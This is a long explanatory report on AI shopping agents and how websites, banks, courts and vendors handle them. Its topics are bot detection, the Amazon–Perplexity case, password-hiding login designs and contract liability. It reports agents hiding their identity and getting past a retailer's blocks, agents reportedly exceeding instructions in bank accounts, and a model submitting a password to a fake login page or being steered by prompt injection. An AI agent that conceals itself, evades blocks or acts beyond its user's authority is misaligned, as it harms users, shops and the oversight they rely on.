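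CAPTCHAs could turn away the agents that cause the least trouble, because an agent from a careful developer stops at the test while one from a careless developer may go through. Even when an agent stops, the user solves the CAPTCHA and the agent carries on. That may be enough for a website worried about bulk sign-ups, because a person has to spend time on each account, but it doesn't help a website that wants no agents at all.

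### How a website can recognise an agent

A website has to recognise agents before it can decide which ones to let in. One clue is the user-agent string, a label that a browser sends with each request to identify itself. But any program can send any label, and the AI Agent Index notes that requests from ChatGPT agent can carry a generic one resembling Chrome's.

ChatGPT agent also signs every request, using the kind of signature used in Web Bot Auth, a system for identifying automated programs. The developer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The agent's software uses the secret key to compute a signature for each request, and the website checks it with the public key. Another program can copy the agent's label but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

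Business Standard reports that Cloudflare, which provides security and other infrastructure to much of the web, accepts these signatures as one way to verify a bot. It can also check whether the request comes from an internet address that the bot's developer has published. To count as verified, a bot also has to follow the site's instructions.

A signature gives a website different information from a CAPTCHA:

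| Evidence | Is a person present? | Which agent is it? | Did the user approve this order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solved CAPTCHA | Probably, unless an agent solved it | Unknown | Unknown |
| A valid signature | Unknown | Known | Unknown |
| A signed-in session | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Business Standard describes authorisation as the missing layer. A July 2026 draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards, proposes a way for users to grant and revoke limited permissions for agents, which online services could verify. Until something like it is in use, a shop that wants to know whether a customer agreed has to ask the customer or trust the agent's developer.

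A website can also use the signature to block the agent, so a developer who expects websites to do this has little reason to sign.

Websites can also post instructions for bots in a file called robots.txt. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* reports that Amazon used this file to tell two of OpenAI's bots to stay away, including the one that fetches live information to answer users' questions. The file isn't legally binding and, like the CAPTCHA rule, works only on bots whose developers have decided to comply.

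### Cloudflare's defaults since September 2026

Cloudflare divides AI traffic into search crawlers, training crawlers and agents that act for a person in real time. Since 15 September 2026, its default settings for new domains have let search crawlers in and blocked the other two on pages that display ads. Website owners can change these settings.

The default covers only pages with ads on new domains. A checkout page is less likely to show ads than a page of search results, so an agent might be unable to open some product pages on a new shop's site but have no trouble with the payment page. The focus on ads suggests that the main concern is revenue, since an advertiser gains little when a program views its ad. Many site owners probably never change the default, so some sites may block agents without anyone there having considered whether to.

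Websites do get a lot of automated traffic, about 57% of all web requests in July 2026 according to Cloudflare. DataDome analysed more than a trillion requests to over 75,000 customer sites between July 2025 and June 2026, and found that AI traffic rose by 82.3%. It also found more automated activity at logins, accounts and transactions. Both companies sell protection against bots, so they benefit if the problem looks large. Their figures also cover much more than shopping agents, and Cloudflare's total includes ordinary search crawlers.

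### Walmart's accident and Amazon's block

Meta introduced its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Muse can open a browser, fill in forms and buy things with a one-time card. Within weeks it had trouble at two of America's largest retailers, for different reasons.

Walmart's checks for human visitors interrupted Meta's assistant Muse, even though Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners. Walmart told reporters that it hadn't intended to stop the assistant, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*. The property site Zillow acknowledges that its defenses against scraping also sometimes block agents it permits. A well-behaved agent is more likely to be blocked by accident, because it stops even at CAPTCHAs that the website didn't intend for it.

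Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon deliberately blocked Muse after Meta declined its request to remove the store from Muse. On the evening of Sunday 20 September, Amazon began showing Muse's users a popup saying that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" broke the Conditions of Use its customers had agreed to.

Amazon made several specific complaints:

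- Meta never told Amazon that Muse would access the store.
- Muse does not identify itself while browsing.
- It appears to capture and store customers' login details.
- It scrapes account data and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's shopping pages.

Meta had already said in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", and that whatever a user shares goes into secure storage, where the agent can use it without seeing it. Several news outlets asked Meta about the block, but it did not respond.

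Meta says the model can't see the passwords, and Amazon says Muse stores them. Both claims could be true, but Amazon may still object to another company holding its customers' passwords, even securely. Meta's answer also doesn't address the complaint that Muse fails to identify itself, though Amazon evidently recognised Muse some other way, since it displayed the popup.

Other businesses restrict agents too. eBay's user agreement bans agents from buying for people without eBay's permission. Where it can, JPMorgan Chase blocks some agents that log in with a customer's details to transfer money. Its chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, warned in October that customers who share their login details could be responsible if an agent does something they didn't want.

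Engadget points out that a deliberate ban and an overly strict security check look much the same to the user. Either way, the agent can't finish and the user has to do the shopping herself.

Shops that want agents can avoid much of this by giving them a separate way in, though this doesn't help agents at shops that refuse them. Meta has announced connectors between Muse and several retailers, including Walmart and Best Buy. A connector gives the agent an interface where the shop decides what information and actions are available, so the agent doesn't have to pass for a person on the ordinary website. Shopify's checkout tools let compatible agents submit an order after the buyer confirms it, and return control to the buyer when she has to authenticate herself.

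### Amazon v. Perplexity

By the time Amazon blocked Muse, it had spent almost a year in court over Perplexity's browser, Comet. Before that, in about late 2024, Amazon had reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using agents in its store. Perplexity agreed, but started again when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to give Comet's assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block it. By early November 2025, Amazon had tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, but neither had kept Comet out.

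Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. It accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000.

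On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from the protected areas of Amazon's store with a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is undecided. Chesney thought it was a close question, but found that Amazon was likely to win. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she ruled this way because Amazon hadn't authorised the access, and it made no difference whether its customers had.

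The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put it on hold before its 17 March start date (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

### What the appeals court decided

On 4 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction. They concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law, because Perplexity had not "accessed" Amazon's computers.

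Their reasoning depended on how Comet works. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon's servers.

Amazon argued that the assistant's actions should count as Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers were still directing it. The judges disagreed. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and they read "whoever" to mean a person or a company. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them describing the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". In their view, the user accessed Amazon with the tool's help.

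The judges were also wary of interpreting a criminal law too broadly. Courts are supposed to read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor. Amazon's reading could have exposed its own customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity get in. Judge John Hinderaker noted that Congress hadn't designed the 1986 law for AI agents and warned of unintended consequences, according to Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026).

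### What it left open

The judges limited their decision to the meaning of "access" and to Comet's design. ZwillGen, another law firm, points out that they didn't decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation, because they had already found that it hadn't accessed Amazon at all. They also didn't consider whether Perplexity could be liable under other kinds of law.

A differently designed agent could fare worse. Ropes & Gray warn that the outcome may change if an agent's developer contacts the website directly. OpenAI's Operator ran its browser on OpenAI's machines, and ChatGPT's cloud browser also runs remotely, so the judges' main argument for Perplexity might not protect OpenAI. The agent's design could decide who wins, even though it has little to do with whether the customer wanted the order or the shop wanted the agent.

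Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, as the court confirmed in a footnote. An earlier dispute suggests that this could work. The Ninth Circuit held that the company hiQ didn't break the anti-hacking law by collecting public data from LinkedIn, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the August decision, but the court let it stand on 10 September. Judge Milan Smith wrote in his August opinion that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

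On 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, claiming that Perplexity's servers contradicted something the company had told the judges. On 1 December, a judge dismissed parts of the new complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). More than a year after Amazon sued, the courts hadn't settled whether Comet may shop on Amazon.

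### Whose permission counts

Perplexity's best argument is that the customer has authorised everything the agent does. Instead of ordering eggs on Amazon by hand, she asks Comet to make the same clicks in her own browser and account. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* notes that Perplexity compared the assistant to autofill, which enters a user's address or card details. If customers can use autofill without the shop's permission, it's not obvious why they should need permission to use a more capable assistant.

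Perplexity also questioned Amazon's motives, accusing it of trying to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon does have a lot of advertising revenue to protect. It also has a feature called Buy for Me that makes purchases on other brands' websites, so it has no objection in principle to an agent shopping elsewhere on a customer's behalf.

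Amazon's best argument is that customers can give an agent only the permissions they have themselves. Amazon owns the store, and customers agreed to its conditions when they signed up. Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which she said should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. The comparison with autofill is also imperfect, because autofill completes a form that the user has opened, while Perplexity's servers direct the assistant around the store.

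Amazon's case is strongest on disclosure. The customer's permission covers her account and her money, but it doesn't entitle Perplexity to hide its agent from Amazon, because a shop can't decide how to treat an agent it can't recognise. The case is weaker when Amazon treats a customer's shopping assistant as a hacker, and the appeals court was right to be cautious about that. Disclosure would also make it easy for a large retailer to block competitors' agents while promoting its own, so Perplexity's concern about competition would remain even if Comet identified itself.

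Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises a similar difficulty in his comments on McCarthy's article. He says website operators need to be able to turn away hostile traffic, but they will also claim more control than they need. If every site could set its own legal barriers, ordinary people might break the rules because they hadn't checked them.

Goldman also asks what the August decision means for Perplexity's users. The judges protected the company by finding that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon. That could mean the user broke Amazon's terms, even if she didn't know they prohibited agents. Amazon would gain little from suing a customer over a small purchase, but a shop that objects to her agent might suspend her account.

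## August 2026: signing in without showing the agent a password

Amazon complained, among other things, that Muse appeared to store customers' login details. Any agent that shops in a customer's account has to be signed in, and the easiest way is for the customer to give it her password. Operator's takeover was meant to make giving it the password unnecessary.

A takeover keeps the password from the model, but the task can't continue past the login page until the user is there to sign in. Wang (2025), in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, writes that users often gave their passwords directly to the AI app so that the agent wouldn't stop halfway. The passwords could then end up in prompts and logs. If she is right, a pause meant to protect passwords led some users to expose them. Wang gives no figures, and her company, 1Password, sells a password manager that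 offers an alternative. But her claim is plausible, because people who want to leave an agent unattended are likely to look for a way around a pause that requires them to return.

### How 1Password signs an agent in

A password manager stores a person's passwords and fills them into login forms. In October 2025, 1Password began offering this service to agents, starting with those run by Browserbase, a company that operates browsers on remote machines. The agent asks for a login, and the user approves or refuses on her own computer. If she approves, 1Password's extension in the remote browser fills in the form. 1Password says that even if she refuses, Browserbase may be able to tell that she has a login for that site.

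On 16 July 2026, 1Password released a version for Claude, which MacRumors' *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (2026) covered the same day. In this version, the agent works in the user's own browser on a Mac. She first pairs the two apps, and 1Password checks that the Claude app really comes from Anthropic. If she then asks Claude to look up an order, the login works like this:

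1. Claude reaches the login page and sends 1Password a request that describes what it wants to do, sometimes with a short reason.
2. The 1Password app shows her the request and a matching login. She can approve it, choose another login or refuse, and she confirms her choice with her fingerprint.
3. Claude stops reading the page.
4. 1Password's browser extension fills in the username, the password and any one-time code, and submits the form.
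5. The extension checks that the submission went through. If it failed, the extension clears the form before Claude looks at the page again.

According to 1Password, Claude sees only the login's name, the username or email address, and the websites saved with it, never the password. While Claude controls a tab, the extension hides its own buttons and suggestions there, so Claude can't click them to reach a login the user hasn't approved.

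1Password for Claude fits Anthropic's rule that Claude in Chrome may not enter sensitive data, because 1Password enters the password instead. The feature can't use passkeys, and 1Password warns that buttons such as "Sign in with Google" may not work. It also can't fill in credit card details, according to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*.

Anthropic writes that access "ends when the task is complete". This refers to the stored login, which the extension keeps in memory until the task ends, or for nine hours at most. The shop's session is separate, so if the shop keeps the user signed in, Claude won't need to log in for the next task and 1Password won't prompt her.

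### Fake login pages

1Password fills in a login only if the page's address matches a website saved with that login. This rule is fixed in the product's code and addresses a failure from Meller's test, in which Claude Opus 4.6 submitted a user's real password to a fake login page. The fake page's address won't match, even if the page looks convincing to the model or the user.

The user can still defeat the rule by accident. If 1Password doesn't suggest the right login, the company's help page has instructions to check that the saved website matches the sign-in page's address and to update it if it doesn't. This is sensible when a shop has moved its login page, but a user who did it on a phishing page would save the scammer's address in her password manager.

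The approval prompt also can't show her what Claude will do in the account, though she can rely on it to show which login she is releasing. 1Password treats everything in Claude's request as an unverified claim, because a hostile page may have misled Claude about why it needs the login. In one of 1Password's promotional examples, the user approves the use of her login and "the audiobook lands in your library". She might well see this as one approval, although signing in and buying are separate stop points.

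### ChatGPT's cloud browser before and after 25 August

In July 2026, OpenAI kept passwords from the agent in ChatGPT's cloud browser by not letting it sign in at all. According to that month's edition of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser worked only on public pages and didn't accept passwords or work with password managers. If a site required a login, the task stopped, and the user had no way to type her password and let the agent continue.

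OpenAI was less strict with the browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes how ChatGPT could wait there while the user signed in. The user and the agent see the same page in that browser, whereas the cloud browser is meant for tasks the user leaves running unattended.

The July rule was safe because an agent can't misuse an account it never enters, but it also ruled out much of what people would want an agent to do. When OpenAI changed the rule, its examples of such tasks included signing up for a utility plan and checking the cost of an X-ray through an insurer's website.

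On 25 August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers a new way to sign in to websites while using the agent (*ChatGPT — Release Notes*, 2026). The agent pauses at a supported login page, and a separate review model checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing. The user sees the website's address and a preview of the login form, and can inspect the live page before going on. She then types her username and password into the secure form, which keeps them from the model. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT doesn't store them.

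| | Operator's takeover | 1Password for Claude | ChatGPT's cloud browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters the password | The user, in the remote browser | 1Password, after the user approves | The user, in a secure form |
| What checks the destination | Mainly the user | A match with the saved address | A review model, then the user |
| What the model sees | Nothing typed during the takeover | The username, but not the password | Neither the username nor the password |
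| Where the session stays | The remote browser | The user's own browser | The remote browser |

All three designs are supposed to hide the password from the model, so the main improvement since Operator is the check on where the password goes. Without that check, the agent can hand control to the user on a phishing page, as in Guardio's test of Comet.

OpenAI's check is more flexible than 1Password's but less certain. A review model can flag an unfamiliar page as suspicious, but it can also be wrong, and OpenAI hasn't published its error rate. If the model misses a fake page, the user has to spot the problem in the address or the preview. OpenAI supports password managers in the cloud browser, and they might also check the page's address against the one saved with the login. But the secure form appears inside ChatGPT, not on the shop's own page, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether a password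 manager would still make that comparison.

The form hasn't replaced the takeover either. When MacStories tried the feature the day after its release, a simple login worked on an iPhone, but the reviewer had to take over the browser to solve a CAPTCHA on Apple's affiliate site. In Safari on a Mac, the feature didn't work at all. Some websites blocked the login, and at times ChatGPT asked the reviewer to take over a browser that had frozen. These were one person's first impressions, but someone who can't get the form to work may be tempted to paste her password into the chat, which OpenAI tells users never to do.

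### What the agent can do after one login

After a login, the website stores a cookie in the browser to recognise the user on later visits. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that this cookie is enough to get into the account without the password or the second factor. With the cloud browser, the cookie stays on a remote computer until it expires or the user clears it. The MacStories reviewer signed in to two sites on an iPhone and could then use both accounts from a Mac without signing in again.

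This is convenient, as OpenAI says, but it also means the agent may pause for the user to log in once and then not again for many tasks.

Suppose that on Monday a user asks ChatGPT when her order from a shop will arrive. She allows it to open the site and signs in through the secure form. The shop already has her address and card. On Thursday she gives ChatGPT another task and goes out. The table shows which approvals ChatGPT should still need in her account. The entries are inferences from OpenAI's help page and how shops usually work, not test results.

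| Later action | What should still stop the agent |
|---|---|
| Opening the shop's site | Nothing, if she has already allowed the site |
| Signing in | Nothing, until the session expires or she clears it |
| Reading her past orders and address | Nothing |
| Filling the basket | Nothing |
| Changing the delivery address | A confirmation, if the model considers the change important enough |
| Starting a free trial that becomes a paid membership | A confirmation, if the model recognises the commitment |
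| Ordering with the saved card | A confirmation in the chat, and possibly a check by the shop or the bank |
| Changing the account's password | A confirmation, and often a request for the current password, which the agent doesn't have |

OpenAI may have monitors running during all of these steps, but they check for signs of trouble and don't routinely prompt her for approval. The first four actions are mostly harmless when she has asked for them, except for reading her details, because a hostile page in another task could try to get the agent to fetch them from the shop.

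The confirmations lower in the table depend on the model recognising that a step needs one. In OpenAI's recall tests, the models used in ChatGPT Work asked for confirmation less reliably before general actions than before financial transactions. Changing a delivery address could easily count as a general action, and the next order would go to the new address.

Hiding the password would not have prevented the $31 egg purchase, because Fowler was already signed in to a shop that had his card. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026) announced ChatGPT Wallet in November. Purchases through the Wallet require a face or fingerprint scan, but an order charged to a card saved with the shop doesn't need to go through it.

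OpenAI also now encourages users to leave the agent unattended. The cloud browser keeps working after users close their computers, and OpenAI's help page for it doesn't mention a watch mode like Operator's. If the model skips a confirmation, the user probably won't be there to notice.

The cloud browser has one clear advantage over the user's own browser. It starts without her existing sessions, so the agent can reach only the accounts she has signed in to there. If she has signed in only to the shop, a hostile page can't send the agent into her email or her bank. Each account she adds weakens this protection.

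She can also bring back the login stop. OpenAI lets users clear the browser data for a single website, which signs the agent out, so the next task there must start with a new login. This takes her perhaps half a minute each time. It seems worth doing for an account that has a saved card and that the agent rarely needs, though most people probably won't remember to do it.

### Why JPMorgan objects to shared logins

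At a bank, a signed-in session can be used to move money. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent", because the risk to its clients and the bank was too high. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* quotes a spokeswoman saying that the bank doesn't permit third parties to obtain customers' credentials and log in on their behalf.

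Keeping the password away from the model makes a leak less likely, but that answers only part of this objection. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains that when an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank's systems can't tell the agent from the customer. The agent has all the customer's permissions and no limits of its own, and it leaves no separate record of what it did. The same is true if the customer typed the password into a secure form.

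JPMorgan does let agents read some information, such as account balances, through a connector like Plaid, which links bank accounts to other apps. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* reports that agents can't send money or pay bills this way, and that the bank has given no date for allowing them to do more. For payments, this is a much stronger limit than a confirmation, because the connection doesn't support them, whatever the model decides. A shop could do something similar by letting agents check a delivery date but not place an order.

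The bank has commercial reasons for its position too. Banks rely on cheap deposits to fund their lending, and agents could move customers' savings from checking accounts that pay about 0.1% interest into alternatives that pay 3.3% or more. JPMorgan is also testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which moves customers' money to earn more. These reasons don't make the security argument wrong, but they give the bank less reason to hurry with a safe connection for other companies' agents.

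Customers who let an agent into their accounts anyway may have to pay for its mistakes. "There's a liability transfer," Dimon said on the same call, as quoted in More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*. JPMorgan's updated agreement treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own. According to Exame's *Bancos dos EUA restringem agentes de IA no acesso a contas* (2026), this applies even when the agent misunderstood the customer or exceeded what they had authorised. More reports that the agreement took effect on 27 October, but National Law Review gives the date as 1 January 2027.

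If a customer asks an agent whether she can afford to pay a bill early and the agent pays it, the payment would count as her own instruction under JPMorgan's terms.

The terms are the bank's position, not a court ruling. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that such warnings don't automatically override federal consumer protection law, which may cover some unauthorised electronic transfers. It is hard to say whether a transfer is unauthorised if the customer signed the agent in but never asked for it.

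It's unclear how often this happens. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, Axios reported that agents had entered accounts at major banks, in many cases with logins customers had provided, and that some appeared to go beyond their instructions. Those claims come from unnamed sources, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

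Other banks have since changed their terms. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi holds customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent. Realtid's *Bankerna* explains that under Wells Fargo's terms, in force since 24 November, a customer who withdraws an agent's access must keep proof that she did so and remains liable until she tells the bank. Clearing the cloud browser's data would sign the agent out of her account, but she would still have to notify Wells Fargo.

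## September 2026: who agrees when an agent accepts the terms

When a bank makes its customers responsible for their agents' mistakes, a customer may learn of the change only from a notice with an "I agree" button. An agent working in her account could click that button for her.

Accepting terms is the easiest stop point to miss. At a login the agent usually lacks the password, and at a checkout the bank may check the charge, but the agent can tick a terms box without a password or an outside check, and the click looks like any other. The shop wants the box ticked, so it has little reason to ask who ticked it. Many shops instead state beside the order button that ordering means accepting the terms, so the agent has no separate step to recognise.

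Some websites don't require a click to accept their terms. Under Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026), people agree by using the site, including through "crawlers, robots, browsers" and similar tools. The terms send most disputes to individual arbitration, so the customer gives up jury trials and class actions. If Target is right that use counts as agreement, an agent that opens a page to check the price of a kettle would commit its user to these terms before reaching any button that requires the user's confirmation.

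### Which products ask first

Companies' published rules differ more on terms and cookie banners than on payments.

| Rules | Accepting terms | Cookie banners |
|---|---|---|
| Google, for developers | The model may not accept them on its own | The user takes over |
| OpenAI, for developers (June 2026) | Not named | Not named |
| Anthropic, for developers | A person should confirm | A person should confirm |
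| Anthropic, for users of Claude in Chrome | Not named | Not named |

Google has the clearest rules, though they aren't fully consistent. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* gives accepting a cookie banner as an example of an action that needs confirmation, whereas Google tells Gemini developers that the user should take over. The confirmation request may also be too vague to help. In Google's sample of a flagged action, the explanation for the user is "Must check check-box", and the user can't tell from that whether the box covers cookies or a year's subscription.

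OpenAI's June guide does not name terms or cookies. The closest action for which the agent must always ask the user is "representing the user to a third party", which could include signing a contract. But the guide also lets the user approve age checks and "are you sure?" warnings in advance, and a model might easily treat a terms box the same way. By November, OpenAI was advising developers more generally to ask for approval before making changes. For its own cloud browser, OpenAI describes a confirmation step before legal commitments.

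Anthropic is stricter with developers than with its own extension. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* doesn't mention terms or cookies in its lists of actions that need explicit permission and actions Claude may not take. The ban on creating accounts should keep Claude away from many terms boxes, since they often appear at sign-up, but it wouldn't cover new terms on an existing account. "Granting authorizations" needs permission, but the guide doesn't define the phrase. In the default mode, Claude also reviews each action for dangers such as prompt injection and data theft, but an ordinary terms box involves neither.

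So a user can't assume that her agent will ask, even if it reliably asks before paying.

### Contracts that no person has read

American law recognised contracts made by software long before AI agents existed. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts at least partly "without review or action by an individual". Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms.

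The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule. A contract doesn't lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

A user therefore can't escape a contract just by proving that nobody read it. Section 14 fits the purchase quite well if the shop's checkout software and her AI agent both count as electronic agents. She is even easier to hold to the contract if she reviews and approves the order herself, because then a person has agreed.

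It is harder to say whether an action she didn't approve counts as hers. The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E*, part of a proposed standard for recording the terms of agents' purchases, lists three ideas courts may use. Actual authority is what she allowed the agent to do. Apparent authority is what the shop could reasonably believe she had allowed. Ratification means she accepted the deal afterwards.

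Fowler's egg order shows how these can support different conclusions. He asked Operator only to find eggs, so he could argue that it had no actual authority to buy any. But Instacart received the order from his signed-in account and had no obvious reason to doubt it. If he kept and ate the eggs, he would also have trouble claiming that he had rejected the purchase.

The protocol paper is not neutral, since it promotes a standard for companies to adopt, but its appendix acknowledges that no binding authority establishes whether an agent that transacts on a site with posted terms thereby accepts them for its user. The Ninth Circuit's view of Comet's assistant as a tool would support treating its clicks as the user's, but the judges weren't deciding who had made a contract.

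Courts have also generally asked whether a website made its terms conspicuous enough, a test they designed for people. An agent that reads a page's code may find a link in tiny grey print as easily as a headline. If courts treat that as notice to the user, shops could bind her to terms she would never have seen herself, but if they don't, she might escape terms her agent read in full.

Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and her co-author Hoffman expect courts to apply existing doctrines, according to a summary by the head of the identity company Trinsic. That seems likely, since a judge deciding a case about a disputed purchase can't wait for a new statute. But the first rulings may then come from cases about small purchases with unusual facts.

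### Mistakes the user had no chance to correct

Section 10 of UETA sometimes lets a person cancel a mistaken order. Suppose she types 11 instead of 1 at an automated checkout, and the shop's software gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She can cancel the order if she promptly tells the shop, follows reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and hasn't used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms.

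The rule gives shops a good reason to show a review page before the final click, because a customer who has had the chance to correct the quantity can no longer rely on this part of the law.

An AI agent makes the rule much less useful to her. If the shop shows a good review page and the agent clicks through it in a second, the shop has still provided the opportunity to correct an error, even though she never saw the page. The wording also covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with the other side's software. If the agent picked the wrong quantity, it is doubtful that she made the error. She would have to rely on the general law of mistake, or argue that the agent exceeded its authority.

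When her own agent asks her to confirm, she regains the chance to catch the error before it takes effect. Her approval could also weaken her position afterwards, because the shop can point to it. The confirmation is worth that risk if the request showed her the quantity and the important terms, rather than just a box that needed ticking.

### More protection in the European Union

The EU also allows contracts made online by conduct or a click, but consumers there have rights that a shop's terms can't remove. Under the E-Commerce Directive, a shop must give customers a way to find and correct input errors before they order. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, an order doesn't bind the customer unless she explicitly acknowledges an obligation to pay, usually through a clearly labelled button.

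As in the United States, it is unclear whether an agent's click can count as the customer's explicit acknowledgement. A strict reading would protect people from purchases they never approved, but might also let customers back out of orders they wanted at the time.

Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, an unfair term doesn't bind a consumer even if she accepted it herself, so her agent can't make it binding by ticking a box. But the directive doesn't help if the agent accepts a fair term that she would have refused.

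International law offers less for now. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* (2026) cites a 2024 model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, but a model law has no force until a country enacts it.

### How retailers assign responsibility

Retailers are setting their own rules before the courts decide. Target allows an AI agent into a customer's account only if both the customer and Target have approved it. The permissions can include signing in, filling carts, placing orders and starting returns, so one approval during setup may cover every later order.

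Target then treats what the agent does "within the scope of your approved permissions" as authorised by the customer. A later sentence in the terms is broader and could cover everything done by an agent she has authorised. If she allowed the agent to fill a cart but not to order, and it ordered anyway, she could argue under the first sentence that the order was outside the scope, while Target might cite the second. She also accepts responsibility for all activity under her account or password.

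The customer can still dispute a purchase, and Target says it will judge disputes by the permissions in force at the time, the evidence of authorisation and the applicable law. She has to review what the agent does and promptly report anything unauthorised to both Target and the agent. This moves the check from before the purchase to after it, which works for a kettle she can return but less well for fresh food.

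Best Buy's terms likewise treat purchases by digital agents as the customer's own, according to Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*. The same article describes a Visa test in which 22 AI models failed about 43% of their shopping tasks. In more than half of the failures, or over one in five of all attempts, the agent bought a product that didn't meet the user's requirements. Under such terms, customers could be responsible for many unwanted purchases. Some payment companies offer protection against agents' errors, but that doesn't change what the customer agreed with the shop.

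The retailers have a reasonable argument. The customer chose the agent and gave it instructions, while the shop only sees an order. If shops had to bear the consequences of every misunderstanding between a customer and her agent, they would have good reason to block agents altogether. The argument is weaker where the shop's page misled the agent, for instance with a pre-ticked box.

### The Legal Context Protocol

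The American Arbitration Association and a company called Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol on 24 June 2026. It is a free standard for recording which terms applied when an agent bought something. The shop puts a small file at a fixed address on its website, where any agent can find it. A draft of the specification from before the launch has four levels, each of which adds to the one before:

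| Level | What it adds | What can remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A link to the terms | Which version applied |
| 2 | A digital fingerprint of the exact text, tied to the transaction | Whether the buyer agreed |
| 3 | A signature made with the buyer's key | Whether the agent had authority to sign |
| 4 | The dispute process, governing law and contacts | Whether a court will enforce the terms |

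The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text of the terms. Changing even one character changes the code, so neither side can later substitute another version. Without it, the party with the better records, usually the shop, has an advantage. At the lowest level, though, the buyer signs nothing. Legal Context Protocol sums up the legal effect as "Proceeding constitutes consent", but its appendix describes that point as unsettled.

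PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports that the Legal Context Protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off. The American Arbitration Association writes that the protocol is "not a checkpoint" and doesn't slow or block a deal. Both descriptions have some basis. The halt comes from the protocol's *Buyer Policy*, a set of limits that the buyer's side can apply before its agent signs. The standard suggests reasons to stop, such as a price above a cap or a first purchase from a seller. But this part is advisory, and buyers aren't required to have a policy. Even when a policy stops a purchase, a "supervisor agent" with more authority can approve it instead of a person.

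Where a developer does build the halt, malicious instructions hidden in the terms can't override it, as they might override a trained pause. The policy software ignores the prose of the terms and checks fields such as the amount and the jurisdiction before the agent can use the signing key.

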